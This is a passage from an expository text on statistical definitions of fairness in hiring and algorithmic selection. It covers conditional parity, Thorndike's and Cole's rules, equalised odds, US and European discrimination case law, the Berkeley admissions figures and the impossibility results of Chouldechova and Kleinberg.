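The total gap is 22 points. The explainable part depends on what each programme's admission rate would have been without discrimination. Žliobaitė and colleagues take the midpoint of the men's and women's rates, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At those rates, the university would have admitted 24% of the women and 36% of the men. The choice of programme therefore explains 12 points, and the other 10 are bad discrimination.

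The midpoint is an assumption. The university could instead keep the number of places in each programme fixed and so use the actual overall admission rates of 17% and 43%. The explainable part would then be about 16 points and the bad part about 6. Žliobaitė and colleagues prefer the midpoint because medicine's low rate is partly due to discrimination, since most of its applicants are women. But they accept that fixed numbers may suit job applications better, so the smaller estimate of the bad part may be right for an employer with a set number of vacancies. Their method also assumes that men and women who apply to the same programme are equally capable.

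A legitimate factor may explain much less than it appears to. Žliobaitė and colleagues also use working hours to explain pay. In their data, women worked an average of 36.4 hours a week and earned $10,900 a year, while men worked 42.4 hours and earned $30,400. Women worked 86% as many hours as men for 36% of the pay. If pay were proportional to hours, the difference in hours would explain only a small part of the difference in pay.

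Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders (2013) developed the idea. *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification* (Kamiran and Žliobaitė, 2013) applies it to recruitment, where an employer may hire more men because more men have higher education. Corbett-Davies and colleagues credit Kamiran's group with a method for achieving conditional statistical parity. The method changes decisions within each legitimate category until the groups' rates match, while keeping the total number selected in that category the same.

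### What each rule holds constant

In *On Conditional Parity as a Notion of Non-Discrimination in Machine Learning* (2017), Ritov, Sun and Zhao showed that several definitions of fairness are versions of one equation. Each definition requires equal selection rates among people who are alike in some respect, and the definitions differ in which respect they use.

| What the people compared have in common | Resulting rule |
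|---|---|
| **Nothing in particular** | Demographic parity |
| **The same certificate, experience or other legitimate factor** | Conditional statistical parity |
| **They would succeed** | Cole's conditional probability rule |
| **The same actual performance, successful or unsuccessful** | Equalised odds |
| **The same estimated chance of success** | A rule that a single risk threshold satisfies |

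The equation in the last row holds under a single threshold because two people with the same estimate always get the same decision, whatever their group. It would also hold for any other procedure that used no information beyond the estimate, including a lottery. The threshold is preferable because it gives the best expected results, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove.

They also prove that the best rule under conditional statistical parity generally needs thresholds that vary with both group and the legitimate factor. Suppose an employer uses a test to choose among certificate holders, and the men who hold the certificate score half a standard deviation higher on average than the women who do. If scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a cutoff at the men's average selects 50% of these men and 31% of these women. To select 50% of the women too, the employer would have to lower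 their cutoff by half a standard deviation. Conditional statistical parity can therefore require group-specific cutoffs, like Thorndike's and Cole's rules.

The employer can avoid this by declaring the test score itself a legitimate factor. Any single cutoff then satisfies the rule, since people with the same score always get the same decision. Among carpenters with the same test result, for example, the racial disparity vanishes, because everyone who passed counts as selected and no one who failed does. The same reasoning would clear Duke Power if it had accepted everyone with a diploma and satisfactory test scores, because black and white applicants who met those requirements would both have had selection rates of 100%. A requirement can't justify itself, so anyone using conditional statistical parity to examine a test has to leave that test out of the legitimate factors.

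Thorndike's rule does not fit the table. Its ratio can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability. For men, it is 1.05 when the certificate is irrelevant. Comparing these ratios is not the same as comparing selection rates among similar people, whichever factor is treated as legitimate.

Equal prediction doesn't fit either, because it reverses the comparison, holding the test result constant and comparing performance.

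### Facts known before hiring and facts known afterwards

Corbett-Davies and colleagues limit legitimate factors to what the decision maker can see at the time. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) allows any feature or combination of features except the decision and the group. Read literally, that would include how well people later do the job. The mathematics is the same for both kinds of fact, but an employer can see only the first kind when hiring.

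An employer knows whether each applicant has a certificate, including those it rejects, so it can find and correct a difference in selection rates before anyone starts work. Under Cole's rule or equalised odds, it can aim for equal rates but can't confirm that it achieved them, because it has no performance records for the people it rejected.

Unfairness can also enter at different points depending on which kind of fact is used. If a training college turned women away, some of the 60 women without certificates might be as able as the women who have them. Under conditional statistical parity, the resulting gap in hiring would count as explained. A comparison based on performance would include those women among the capable applicants, but it would depend on whether the measure of performance was fair.

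Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that a lender's model may treat all loan applicants fairly even though discrimination earlier in the process determined who became an applicant. By this reasoning, even demographic parity among job applicants is conditional on their having applied.

### The qualified pool in American law

American courts restricted comparisons to qualified people decades before computer scientists defined conditional statistical parity. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the government accused a school district near St. Louis of deliberately discriminating against black teachers. Fewer than 2% of its teachers were black, but the trial court saw nothing suspicious in this because only about 2% of the pupils were black.

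The Supreme Court held that the trial court should instead have compared the district's teachers with the qualified teachers in the local labour market. The Court explained that the general population can be a reasonable comparison for a job such as driving a truck, because many people can drive one or could easily learn, but is of little use for a job that requires special qualifications.

Restricting the comparison to qualified teachers did not settle the case, because the parties disagreed about which area to include. In St. Louis County, 5.7% of teachers were black. Adding the city of St. Louis raised the figure to 15.4%, partly because the city's schools were trying to maintain a teaching staff that was half black. Over two years, 3.7% of Hazelwood's new teachers were black. The Court thought the difference between 3.7% and 5.7% might be small enough to weaken the government's case,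 while the difference from 15.4% might strengthen it. It sent the case back to the trial court to decide which area was right. Justice White joined the decision but had reservations about relying on area-wide figures instead of data on actual applicants.

*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) applied the same comparison to disparate impact, which does not require proof of intent. At two companies' salmon canneries in Alaska, most line workers were Filipino or Alaska Native, while most workers in the other jobs, nearly all of which paid more, were white. A lower court had held that this contrast was enough evidence of disparate impact to make the companies justify their hiring practices. The Supreme Court disagreed because many of the better-paid jobs required skills that line work did not provide. At one cannery, 52% of line workers were nonwhite, compared with about 15% to 17% of new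 hires in office and medical jobs. The Court said that these hiring figures would hardly suggest disparate impact if nonwhites made up an even smaller share of the applicants and of the qualified labour market.

The majority added that the analysis would change if the companies' own practices had discouraged qualified nonwhite people from applying. The workers had complained of such barriers, including separate hiring channels and a practice of not promoting from within. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, objected that the majority had ruled out comparisons within a workforce even where the structure of an industry made any other comparison meaningless. His objection is persuasive when an employer's recruitment helps determine who appears in the qualified pool. The majority would require the complainants to prove this happened, which can be hard without reliable figures on who would otherwise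 have applied.

*Wards Cove* also kept the burden of persuasion on plaintiffs throughout the case. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, according to EBSCO's *Wards Cove Packing Company v. Atonio*, and the employer now bears the burden of justifying a practice.

Because of that division of the burden, it matters when a court takes a qualification into account. Suppose a rejected woman challenges the certificate requirement in the earlier example. If the court counts only certificate holders as qualified, it compares 40 of 80 men with 20 of 40 women and finds no disparity. The employer then doesn't have to justify the requirement, and the woman has to prove that the job doesn't need the certificate. If the court compares all applicants, it finds rates of 42% for men and 26% for women, and the employer has to prove that the job does need it.

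In *Wards Cove*, the Court referred to "otherwise-qualified applicants". The word "otherwise" suggests restricting the pool to people who meet the undisputed qualifications, whether or not they meet the one under challenge. This is sensible, because a court that also restricted the pool by the disputed requirement would have had to dismiss *Griggs* at the first step.

### Conditional demographic disparity in Europe

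European law has a similar two-part structure. According to *Fairness in AI* (Giannopoulos, Psalla and colleagues, 2024), indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a disproportionate disadvantage. The rule can still be lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, found that European courts had no consistent way of measuring disadvantage. Judges often asked whether the protected group made up most of the people whom a rule harmed. This test worked well enough in early cases about women, who are about half the population, but it gives small minorities little protection. Suppose a company with 100 white and ten black employees adopts a rule that harms all ten black employees. The company would pass the test if the rule also harmed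 ten white employees.

Wachter and colleagues proposed a measure called conditional demographic disparity. Among people who share a set of attributes R, it compares a group's share of those rejected with its share of those selected. There is a disparity against women, for instance, when

women's share of the rejected with attributes R > women's share of the selected with attributes R

In the certificate example, women are 56% of all rejected applicants and 38% of those hired. Women are a third of both the rejected and the hired among certificate holders, and three-quarters of both among applicants without a certificate. The overall disparity disappears once we compare people with the same certificate status, as it did when we compared selection rates.

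Wachter and colleagues demonstrate the measure on graduate admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley, which the statistician Peter Bickel and colleagues had analysed in 1975. The university admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. Counts are public for six unnamed departments and give the following admission rates.

| Department | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
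| **A** | 62% | 82% |
| **B** | 60% | 68% |
| **C** | 37% | 34% |
| **D** | 33% | 35% |
| **E** | 28% | 24% |
| **F** | 6% | 7% |
| **All six** | 44% | 30% |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments but a much lower rate overall. Half of the men but only 7% of the women had applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants.

Across the six departments, women were 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. Wachter and colleagues calculated these shares separately for each department and averaged them, giving more weight to departments with more applicants. The averages were 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, a slight advantage for women.

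Žliobaitė and colleagues conclude from the Berkeley figures that there was no discrimination against women. That follows only if the choice of department is a legitimate explanation for the gap in admission rates. It probably is when judging whether each department's admissions staff treated men and women alike, but it is less convincing when judging the university as a whole, because a university influences how many places each subject has. If it had given fewer places to subjects because women wanted to study them, a comparison within departments would have hidden the unfairness.

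Wachter and colleagues want their measure to show judges how large a disparity is. They leave it to the courts to decide which factors to hold constant, whom to include in the comparison and how much disparity is too much. They argue that if developers built those choices into their systems, companies would be setting the limits of lawful inequality without democratic legitimacy. The drawback is that an employer who wants to check a model before using it has to guess which factors a court would accept.

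### Choosing the legitimate factors

Recent work has not produced a formula for choosing the legitimate factors. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), which examines demographic targets for AI-generated content, notes that the mathematics of conditional parity does not make the analyst's choice of factors "self-justifying". It says that earlier researchers, including Ritov, Kamiran and their colleagues, relied on law or expert knowledge to choose the factors and warned that the factors can reflect past unfairness.

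*Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) requires whoever specifies the rule to choose the factors in advance, from background knowledge. This at least prevents an employer from trying one factor after another until a gap disappears. It also keeps critics from searching through every combination of attributes, which Wachter and colleagues point out would find disparities by chance even in an unbiased system. They recommend testing a single combination only when there was already good reason to suspect bias there, and otherwise combining the results.

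Some factors are too closely tied to group membership to explain a difference between groups. Žliobaitė and colleagues give the example of being a wife or a husband, which can hardly justify a difference between women and men. Checking the equation would not reveal the mistake of conditioning on such a factor. If every wife in the data is a woman and every husband a man, neither category includes both sexes, so there is nothing to compare and the condition can't fail.

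Sargeant and Magnusson (2024) explain in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* that, under British law, courts treat a criterion that corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic as if it were that characteristic. Examples include pregnancy and a statutory retirement age that differed between men and women.

Most disputed factors are only partly related to group membership. Sargeant and Magnusson imagine a shop manager who sets a minimum height so that every employee can reach the high shelves. Men and women of the same height have the same chance of a job, but the rule excludes more women. Calling height legitimate would be premature, because the manager might be able to provide a step or rearrange the shelves. Whether a factor is legitimate can depend on how easily the employer could do without it, which no one can learn from the hiring data.

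Sargeant and Magnusson also criticise conditional statistical parity for measuring only a model's predictions, not whether they are correct. They propose "conditional estimation parity", which accounts for errors in the estimates, so that a court can distinguish a real difference between groups from a model's mistakes about them.

The law may forbid basing a decision on a difference even when the difference is real and improves predictions. Insurers in the European Union could use sex to set premiums if they had statistics to support it. The European Court of Justice barred this from 2012, and insurers had to look for information more directly related to the actual risk.

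## How far the definitions differ on the same applicants

Cole's report applies the competing rules to the same imaginary applicants, which shows how much the choice of rule matters. In Case B, the example with one regression line, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places.

### Case B in full

As before, the minority averages one standard deviation lower than the majority on the test and half a standard deviation lower on performance. The test's validity is .5, and 50% of the majority and 31% of the minority would succeed. Both measures are normally distributed, with the same spread in each group.

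| Rule | Minority cutoff | Majority cutoff | Minority selected | Majority selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal prediction** | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.19 |
| **Thorndike** | 0.11 | 0.78 | 13.3% | 21.6% | 0.62 |
| **Cole** | –0.02 | 0.81 | 16.4% | 20.9% | 0.78 |
| **Demographic parity** | –0.16 | 0.84 | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |

The cutoffs are in standard deviations above or below the majority's average score. The minority's selection rate varies much more from rule to rule than the majority's, because moving one place between the groups changes the minority's rate by one percentage point and the majority's by a quarter of a point.

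An employer that followed Cole's rule would still fall just short of the four-fifths threshold. Every rule except equal prediction also requires a lower cutoff for the minority, which US law forbids. Patty and Penn (2022) describe this in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* as a conflict between disparate treatment (different standards for different groups) and disparate impact. Reducing one can increase the other, and an employer generally can't eliminate both.

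Conditional statistical parity has no row in the table because its result depends on which factors count as legitimate. The minority gets 4.5% if the test score counts and 20% if nothing does, so two people who both endorse the rule could reach results that differ as much as any two rows in the table.

### What the extra places cost

Cole concluded that the overall success rate among those selected differs very little from rule to rule. Her assumptions for Case B lead to these figures:

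| Rule | Successes among the 100 selected | Precision, minority | Precision, majority | Chance for the successful, minority | Chance for the successful, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal prediction** | 76.3 | 74% | 76% | 10% | 37% |
| **Thorndike** | 75.6 | 63% | 77% | 27% | 34% |
| **Cole** | 75.0 | 61% | 78% | 32% | 32% |
| **Demographic parity** | 74.3 | 59% | 78% | 38% | 31% |

Choosing 100 applicants at random would produce about 46 successes. Using the test adds 30 successes under equal prediction and 28 under demographic parity, so even the rule that produces the fewest successes keeps most of the benefit of testing.

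The loss is small because the applicants who change places have fairly similar chances of success. Moving from equal prediction to Cole's rule replaces 12 majority applicants, about eight of whom would have succeeded, with 12 minority applicants, about seven of whom would. The change affects applicants much more than the employer. A minority applicant who could do the job has a 10% chance of getting it under equal prediction and a 32% chance under Cole's rule.

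The choice of definition also matters to individuals near the cutoffs. Under Cole's rule, the last minority applicant accepted has about a 50% chance of success, while the employer rejects majority applicants with chances of up to 68%. Under demographic parity, these figures are 46% and 69%.

Demographic parity would lose more successes if more of the applicants came from the lower-scoring group. Cole also exchanged the two groups' data, so that the 400 majority applicants had the lower averages. A single cutoff must then be much lower to fill the places, at only 0.10 standard deviations above the higher-scoring group's average, and the lower-scoring group gets 54 places. Demographic parity would give that group 80 places and produce almost three fewer successes than the single cutoff, compared with two fewer before the exchange.

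### Any two rules imply a third

The formula that connected Cole's rule to Thorndike's can be rearranged as

selection rate / success rate = chance for the successful / precision

In terms of the four outcomes, the right-hand side is [TP / (TP + FN)] / [TP / (TP + FP)]. The number of correct selections, TP, cancels out and leaves Thorndike's ratio, (TP + FP) / (TP + FN).

The identity holds for any group in which the employer makes at least one correct selection, whatever the distribution of scores. If two groups match on any two of the three quantities, they must also match on the third. An employer therefore cannot satisfy both Thorndike's rule and Cole's rule if precision differs between the groups.

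For the carpenters, the identity gives 0.845 / 0.870 = 0.97 in the white group and 0.500 / 0.615 = 0.81 in the black group, the same ratios as before.

In Case B, Thorndike's rule leaves the minority's precision at 0.82 of the majority's. Successful minority applicants therefore have 0.82 of the chance of selection that successful majority applicants have (27.4% against 33.5%). Lowering the minority's cutoff further would equalise these chances but widen the gap in precision. To equalise precision, the employer would have to raise the minority's cutoff until only about 3% of minority applicants were selected.

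A more accurate test could satisfy all three rules even though the groups' success rates differ. Suppose a test gave the white carpenters the same results as before and passed, on average, 13.5 of the 16 good black carpenters and two of the 29 poor ones. In both groups, precision would be 87%, good carpenters would have an 85% chance of passing, and Thorndike's ratio would be 0.97. But the test would fail equalised odds, because 45% of the poor white carpenters would pass, compared with 7% of the poor black carpenters.

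### Darlington's four conditions

Darlington's restatement of the rules as correlations, which Hutchinson and Mitchell recount, also shows how what each rule requires depends on the test's validity. Here, c is the correlation between group membership and job performance, and r is the test's validity. The columns on the right assume that c is .2.

| Rule | Correlation allowed between group and score | Validity .25 | Validity .5 | Validity .9 |
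|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal prediction (Cleary)** | c / r | .80 | .40 | .22 |
| **Constant ratio (Thorndike)** | c | .20 | .20 | .20 |
| **Equal scores at equal performance** | c × r | .05 | .10 | .18 |
| **Demographic parity** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each condition requires a different kind of error to be uncorrelated with group membership. Let X be the test score and Y job performance, both in standard deviations, and let r be the correlation between them. Cleary's condition applies to Y − rX, the amount by which people outperform the prediction from their score. Thorndike's condition applies to the difference X − Y. The condition for equal scores at equal performance applies to X − rY, the amount by which people's scores exceed the prediction from their performance.

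Darlington reached that last condition by assuming that group membership affects test scores only through performance, so that people who perform equally well have the same distribution of scores in every group. Cole noted in a footnote that her rule satisfies the same condition. Her rule is close to Darlington's condition but not identical, because it puts everyone above the criterion cutoff into one category.

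As validity falls, Cleary's condition allows a stronger correlation between scores and group membership, while the condition for equal scores at equal performance allows only a weaker one. In this example, no test with a validity below .2 could meet Cleary's condition, because it would require a correlation above 1. As validity approaches 1, the first three conditions converge on a correlation of .2, but demographic parity still requires zero.

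### How many points each rule would add

The same reasoning shows how many points an employer would have to add to the lower-scoring group's test scores to satisfy each rule with a single cutoff. Suppose the groups' average test scores differ by m standard deviations. The groups have the same spread on both measures and the same validity r, and one regression line fits both groups, so their average performance differs by rm. Adding a points to each score in the lower-scoring group reduces the score gap to m – a.

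Equal prediction needs no adjustment, because one line already fits both groups, so a = 0. Thorndike's condition is that the score gap should equal the performance gap:

m – a = rm, so a = (1 – r)m

To equalise scores at equal performance, the employer has to add the score gap between equally good performers, which the section on Cole's rule gave as

a = (1 – r²)m

Demographic parity requires the groups to have the same average score, so a = m. The National Academies give the formulas (1 – r²)m and m for two ways of adjusting scores on the government's GATB.

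With a gap of one standard deviation, the adjustments are:

| Rule | Formula | Validity .3 | Validity .5 | Validity .9 | Validity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal prediction** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Thorndike** | (1 – r)m | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| **Equal scores at equal performance** | (1 – r²)m | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0 |
| **Demographic parity** | m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a validity of .3, equalising scores at each level of performance requires almost the same adjustment as demographic parity. With a perfect test, only demographic parity requires an adjustment, because the whole score gap then reflects a difference in performance.

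The table holds the score gap constant, so the performance gap grows with validity. For an employer choosing between tests, the performance gap is fixed, because applicants' performance does not depend on which test the employer uses. If that gap is 0.3 standard deviations and every test meets Cleary's standard, a test with a validity of .3 will have a score gap of 1.0, and one with a validity of .6 will have a score gap of 0.5. Switching to the better test reduces Thorndike's adjustment from 0.70 to 0.20, the adjustment for equal scores at equal performance from 0.91 to 0.32, and the adjustment for demographic parity from 1.00 to 0.50. A better test therefore reduces both errors and the differences between the definitions.

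#### Where the formulas are only approximate

Thorndike's rule compares selection rates with success rates, while the formula (1 – r)m compares averages. The formula satisfies the rule exactly only when each group's selection rate equals its success rate. In Case B, that would take 231 places, enough to select 50% of the majority and 31% of the minority. With only 100 places, if the employer adds 0.50 to minority applicants' scores, 10.4% of them are selected. Thorndike's rule requires 13.3%, so the employer has to add 0.67 instead.

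The formula (1 – r²)m only approximates Cole's rule, because success covers a range of performance levels. In Case B, adding 0.75 gives minority applicants who would succeed a 30% chance of selection, compared with 33% for majority applicants who would succeed. An adjustment of 0.83 makes the chances equal, as Cole's rule requires.

#### When the regression lines differ

If one line doesn't fit both groups, the performance gap has to come from data. With d_X for the gap in test scores and d_Y for the gap in performance, the adjustments become

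| Rule | Points added to the lower-scoring group | Illinois Bell study |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal prediction** | d_X – d_Y / r | –1.02 |
| **Thorndike** | d_X – d_Y | 0.39 |
| **Equal scores at equal performance** | d_X – r × d_Y | 0.59 |
| **Demographic parity** | d_X | 0.62 |

The right-hand column uses the validation study from the *Melendez* lawsuit, in which Latino employees scored 0.62 standard deviations lower than white employees on the test and 0.23 lower on performance. The figures are calculated assuming the white employees' validity of .14 applies to both groups. Thorndike's rule would add about 0.4 standard deviations to the Latino employees' scores, while equal prediction would subtract about one.

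The deduction is large because the regression line is nearly flat, so it takes a large change in scores to offset even the test's slight overprediction. The deduction would be a poor basis for adjusting scores, and an employer with a test this weak would do better to replace it.

#### The price in predicted performance

According to Cole, Darlington rejected all four conditions as definitions of fairness. He proposed that an institution state openly how much performance it would give up to select a member of a particular group. If that amount is k, the institution treats a minority applicant with predicted performance Y as equal to a majority applicant with predicted performance Y + k.

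In Case B, setting k to 0.5 standard deviations produces demographic parity. Each point on the test predicts half a point of performance, so halving the adjustment under each of the other rules gives the k it implies. Thorndike's adjustment of 0.67 implies a k of about 0.34, and Cole's 0.83 implies about 0.42. Equal prediction implies a k of zero. Someone who finds Thorndike's principle attractive might hesitate on learning that it implies a k of a third of a standard deviation, while someone who dislikes explicit preferences might find that value modest.

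### The impossibility results

A 2016 dispute over COMPAS, software that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, drew computer scientists' attention to the conflict. The news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were about twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. The software's maker replied that the label was about equally accurate for both groups. ProPublica compared error rates among people with the same outcome, while the company compared outcomes among people with the same label.

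The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why both could be right. Her argument starts from an equation that links precision to the errors among unsuccessful people. In hiring terms, if p is a group's success rate,

chance for the unsuccessful = [p / (1 – p)] × [(1 – precision) / precision] × chance for the successful

The derivation starts with the successful people whom the employer selects, whose share of the group is p × chance for the successful. For each of them, the employer also selects (1 – precision) / precision people who will fail. Multiplying the two quantities gives the false acceptances as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 – p gives them as a share of the unsuccessful.

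For the white carpenters, the equation gives 3.55 × 0.15 × 0.845 = 0.45, the share of poor white carpenters who passed. In the black group, 16 carpenters were good and 29 were poor, so p / (1 – p) is 0.55 instead of 3.55. If precision and good carpenters' chance of passing were the same in both groups, poor black carpenters' chance of passing would have to be 0.07. The imaginary test that satisfied Thorndike's rule, Cole's rule and equal precision had these same rates, 45% and 7%. When success rates differ, equal precision and equalised odds can both hold only if the employer makes no false acceptances or selects none of the applicants who would succeed.

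Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a cutoff. They considered three conditions for a score that states each person's probability of success:

- **Calibration:** in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% succeed, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance among the successful:** successful people have the same average score in every group.
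- **Balance among the unsuccessful:** unsuccessful people have the same average score in every group.

The proof is short. Let y be the average score of successful people and x the average score of unsuccessful people. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its success rate p:

p × y + (1 – p) × x = p

Rearranging gives

x / (1 – y) = p / (1 – p)

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, so the left side is the same for both. If the success rates differ, the right side differs between the groups, and the equation can't hold for both. The only exception is a perfect score, where x is 0 and y is 1, which makes the division impossible.

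Suppose the employer in Case B knew each applicant's correct probability of success given their test score. These probabilities would average 58% among successful majority applicants and 41% among successful minority applicants. Among unsuccessful applicants, they would average 42% for the majority and 26% for the minority. So even with correct probabilities, minority applicants who would succeed would have a slightly lower average probability than majority applicants who would fail. More information about the applicants could reduce this difference.

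Earlier writers on testing had found much of this. Darlington proved in 1971 that Cleary's and Thorndike's conditions usually conflict. In 1989 the National Academies wrote that a test can be fair in both prediction and selection only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same joint distribution of scores and performance. Hutchinson and Mitchell also cite Sawyer and colleagues, who observed in the 1970s that treating applicants with equal predictions alike does not produce equal selection rates for applicants who would be equally successful.

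The newer theorems, by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues, are more general than Darlington's because they hold for any distribution and any scoring method. A more sophisticated model therefore cannot solve the problem unless it is perfect.

The definitions take the groups' success rates as given. Patty and Penn contrast this with economic models of statistical discrimination, in which applicants may decide whether to acquire a skill based on how they expect employers to treat them. In some of these models, two groups start out identical but come to behave differently because of what employers and applicants believe about each other. If this happens, the difference in success rates that creates the conflict is partly a result of past selection. An employer still can't satisfy all the conditions for today's applicants, but its choice of rule could affect how far apart the groups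 are in future.

### Measuring ability and predicting performance

A related conflict arises even if nobody sets a cutoff or divides people into successes and failures. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. Roger Millsap showed in 1997 that, apart from some unusual situations, a test can't have measurement invariance and also meet Cleary's standard when the groups differ in ability. The two sound much alike, and Borsboom and colleagues think many psychologists have treated them as nearly the same property.

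The conflict comes from measurement error, which can produce overprediction by itself. Suppose two groups differ by one standard deviation in ability and the test measures both in the same way, with a reliability of .80. The best estimate of a person's ability lies between their score and their group's average:

estimated ability = group average + 0.80 × (score – group average)

For two people with the same score, the estimate is 0.2 standard deviations lower for the one from the lower-scoring group. If performance depends on ability, a single regression line will overpredict that group's performance.

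To remove the overprediction, the test's publisher would have to widen the score gap from 1.0 to 1.25 standard deviations. Borsboom and colleagues note that adding questions biased against the lower-scoring group is one way to make such a test unbiased by Cleary's standard. They regard this as a strong reason to define test bias by measurement invariance instead. They also object that equal prediction depends on which measure of performance researchers choose and when they collect it.

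The argument is convincing about the test itself, because a publisher shouldn't be able to remove bias by adding biased questions. It is less helpful to an employer, which has only the scores and will still expect too much of one group if it uses one prediction line for everyone.

Borsboom and colleagues do not think measurement invariance can define fair selection either. If the groups differ only in average ability, an invariant test with one cutoff gives suitable members of the lower-scoring group a smaller chance of selection than suitable members of the other group, and a smaller share of the people it selects from the lower-scoring group are suitable. However, the test also rejects a larger share of that group's unsuitable members, and a larger share of the people it rejects from that group are unsuitable.

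They say that making the test equally accurate for both groups in all these respects would require different cutoffs, which many people consider unfair. Chouldechova's equation shows that if the test makes mistakes and the groups' success rates differ, even different cutoffs cannot make precision, suitable applicants' chance of selection and unsuitable applicants' chance of selection all equal across the groups.

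## Do Thorndike's and Cole's rules express a principle of fairness?

In 1976 the psychologists Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick argued that Thorndike's and Cole's rules have a more basic fault than conflicting with other definitions, because each rule conflicts with the same rule stated for rejection and failure instead of selection and success. Their article led an issue of the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted to fair selection. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on formal definitions of fairness seems to have stopped almost immediately afterwards.

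### Matching rejections to failures

Thorndike's rule ties each group's selections to its successes. By the same reasoning, Petersen and Novick argued, rejections should match failures:

rejection rate of A / failure rate of A = rejection rate of B / failure rate of B

The rejection rate is 1 minus the selection rate, and the failure rate is 1 minus the success rate. In Cole's Case B, where 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places, Thorndike's rule gives these results:

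| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| **Selection rate** | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| **Success rate** | 30.9% | 50% |
| **Selection rate / success rate** | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| **Rejection rate** | 86.7% | 78.4% |
| **Failure rate** | 69.1% | 50% |
| **Rejection rate / failure rate** | 1.25 | 1.57 |

The employer treats the groups equally if we compare selections with successes, but is unfair to the majority if we compare rejections with failures, because the majority has more rejections for each applicant who would fail. With only 100 places, no choice of cutoffs would equalise the ratio of rejections to failures. Even if the employer rejected every minority applicant, the ratio would be 1.45 for the minority and 1.50 for the majority.

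A little algebra shows when both demands can hold. Let the groups' success rates be p and q. Under Thorndike's rule, their selection rates are kp and kq, where k is the constant ratio. Matching rejections to failures then requires

(1 – kp) / (1 – p) = (1 – kq) / (1 – q)

which simplifies to (1 – k)(p – q) = 0. Either the groups have the same success rate, or k is 1 and the employer selects exactly as many people from each group as would succeed. In Case B, that would take 231 places.

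Lloyd Bond, an education researcher, reviewed the objection in the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Validity of Testing in Education and Employment* (1993) and noted that Petersen and Novick also worried that Thorndike's and Cole's rules could discriminate against some minorities, such as Japanese Americans. The rules usually give the higher-scoring group fewer places than a single cutoff would, and that group may be a minority. If the 100 minority applicants in Case B had the higher averages, a single cutoff would give them 46 places and Thorndike's rule would give them 29.

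Thorndike could reply that people who would succeed have a claim to a place, but that there is no duty to reject people who would fail. But his rule counts false acceptances among a group's selections, so the group's places need not go to people who would succeed. It is therefore hard to see why only successes should determine the group's share.

### The same objection to Cole's rule

Cole's rule gives applicants who would succeed the same chance of selection in every group. A corresponding rule would give applicants who would fail the same chance of rejection in every group. The two rules can conflict, but in Case B they barely do. The cutoffs that satisfy Cole's rule reject about 91% of the applicants who would fail in each group, and the groups' rates differ by at most about 0.1 percentage points. With about 243 places instead of 100, the difference would be one percentage point.

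The conflict is much larger in the carpenters' table. If the employer satisfied Cole's rule by also selecting 22 of the black carpenters who failed the test, it would reject 55% of the poor white carpenters but only 26% of the poor black ones.

The reply that only applicants who would succeed have a claim to be selected defends Cole's rule better than Thorndike's, because her rule concerns those applicants. A capable applicant can complain about having a smaller chance of selection than equally capable applicants from another group, but an applicant who would fail has a weaker complaint about being rejected, even if similar applicants from another group are more likely to be selected.

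Anyone who thinks both complaints matter can adopt equalised odds, which applies Cole's rule to applicants who would succeed and the same rule to those who would fail. In Case B, an employer could satisfy it by changing Cole's cutoffs very little, but for the carpenters it required a lottery that sharply reduced good white carpenters' chances. Petersen and Novick had considered equalised odds but wrongly believed that it required equal success rates, so their case against Cole was weaker than they thought.

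### Replacing ratios with differences

Sorel Cahan and Eyal Gamliel blame the inconsistency in Thorndike's rule on its use of ratios. In *Definition and measurement of selection bias* (2006), they propose comparing differences instead:

selection rate of A – success rate of A = selection rate of B – success rate of B

Switching to rejections and failures only reverses the sign on each side, so the two sides remain equal. This "constant difference" therefore avoids Petersen and Novick's objection.

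But it also gives up most of what Thorndike wanted. In Case B, the equation gives selection rates of 4.7% for the minority and 23.8% for the majority, almost the same as under the single cutoff that Thorndike thought unfair. Both rates are 26 percentage points below the groups' success rates, a reduction of 85% for the minority and 52% for the majority. With fewer than about 77 places, the equation would require a negative selection rate for the minority.

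These results come from the shortage of places. In *Prediction Bias and Selection Bias*, Cahan and Gamliel treat such a shortage as a special case, in which an employer rejects acceptable applicants only because there are too many of them. One way to deal with a shortage is to count only as many successes as there are places. Hutchinson and Mitchell describe a condition of this kind that Jones proposed in 1973. It compares a group's share of the top scorers with its share of the same number of top performers.

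In Case B, the 100 best performers would include about 10.4% of the minority applicants and 22.4% of the majority. If the employer selects these proportions, k is 1, so Thorndike's rule, its mirror image and the constant difference all hold. This makes Thorndike's rule consistent, but "success" then means being among the 100 best instead of being able to do the job, so who counts as successful depends partly on the number of openings. The minority also gets ten places instead of 13.

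### Putting a value on each outcome

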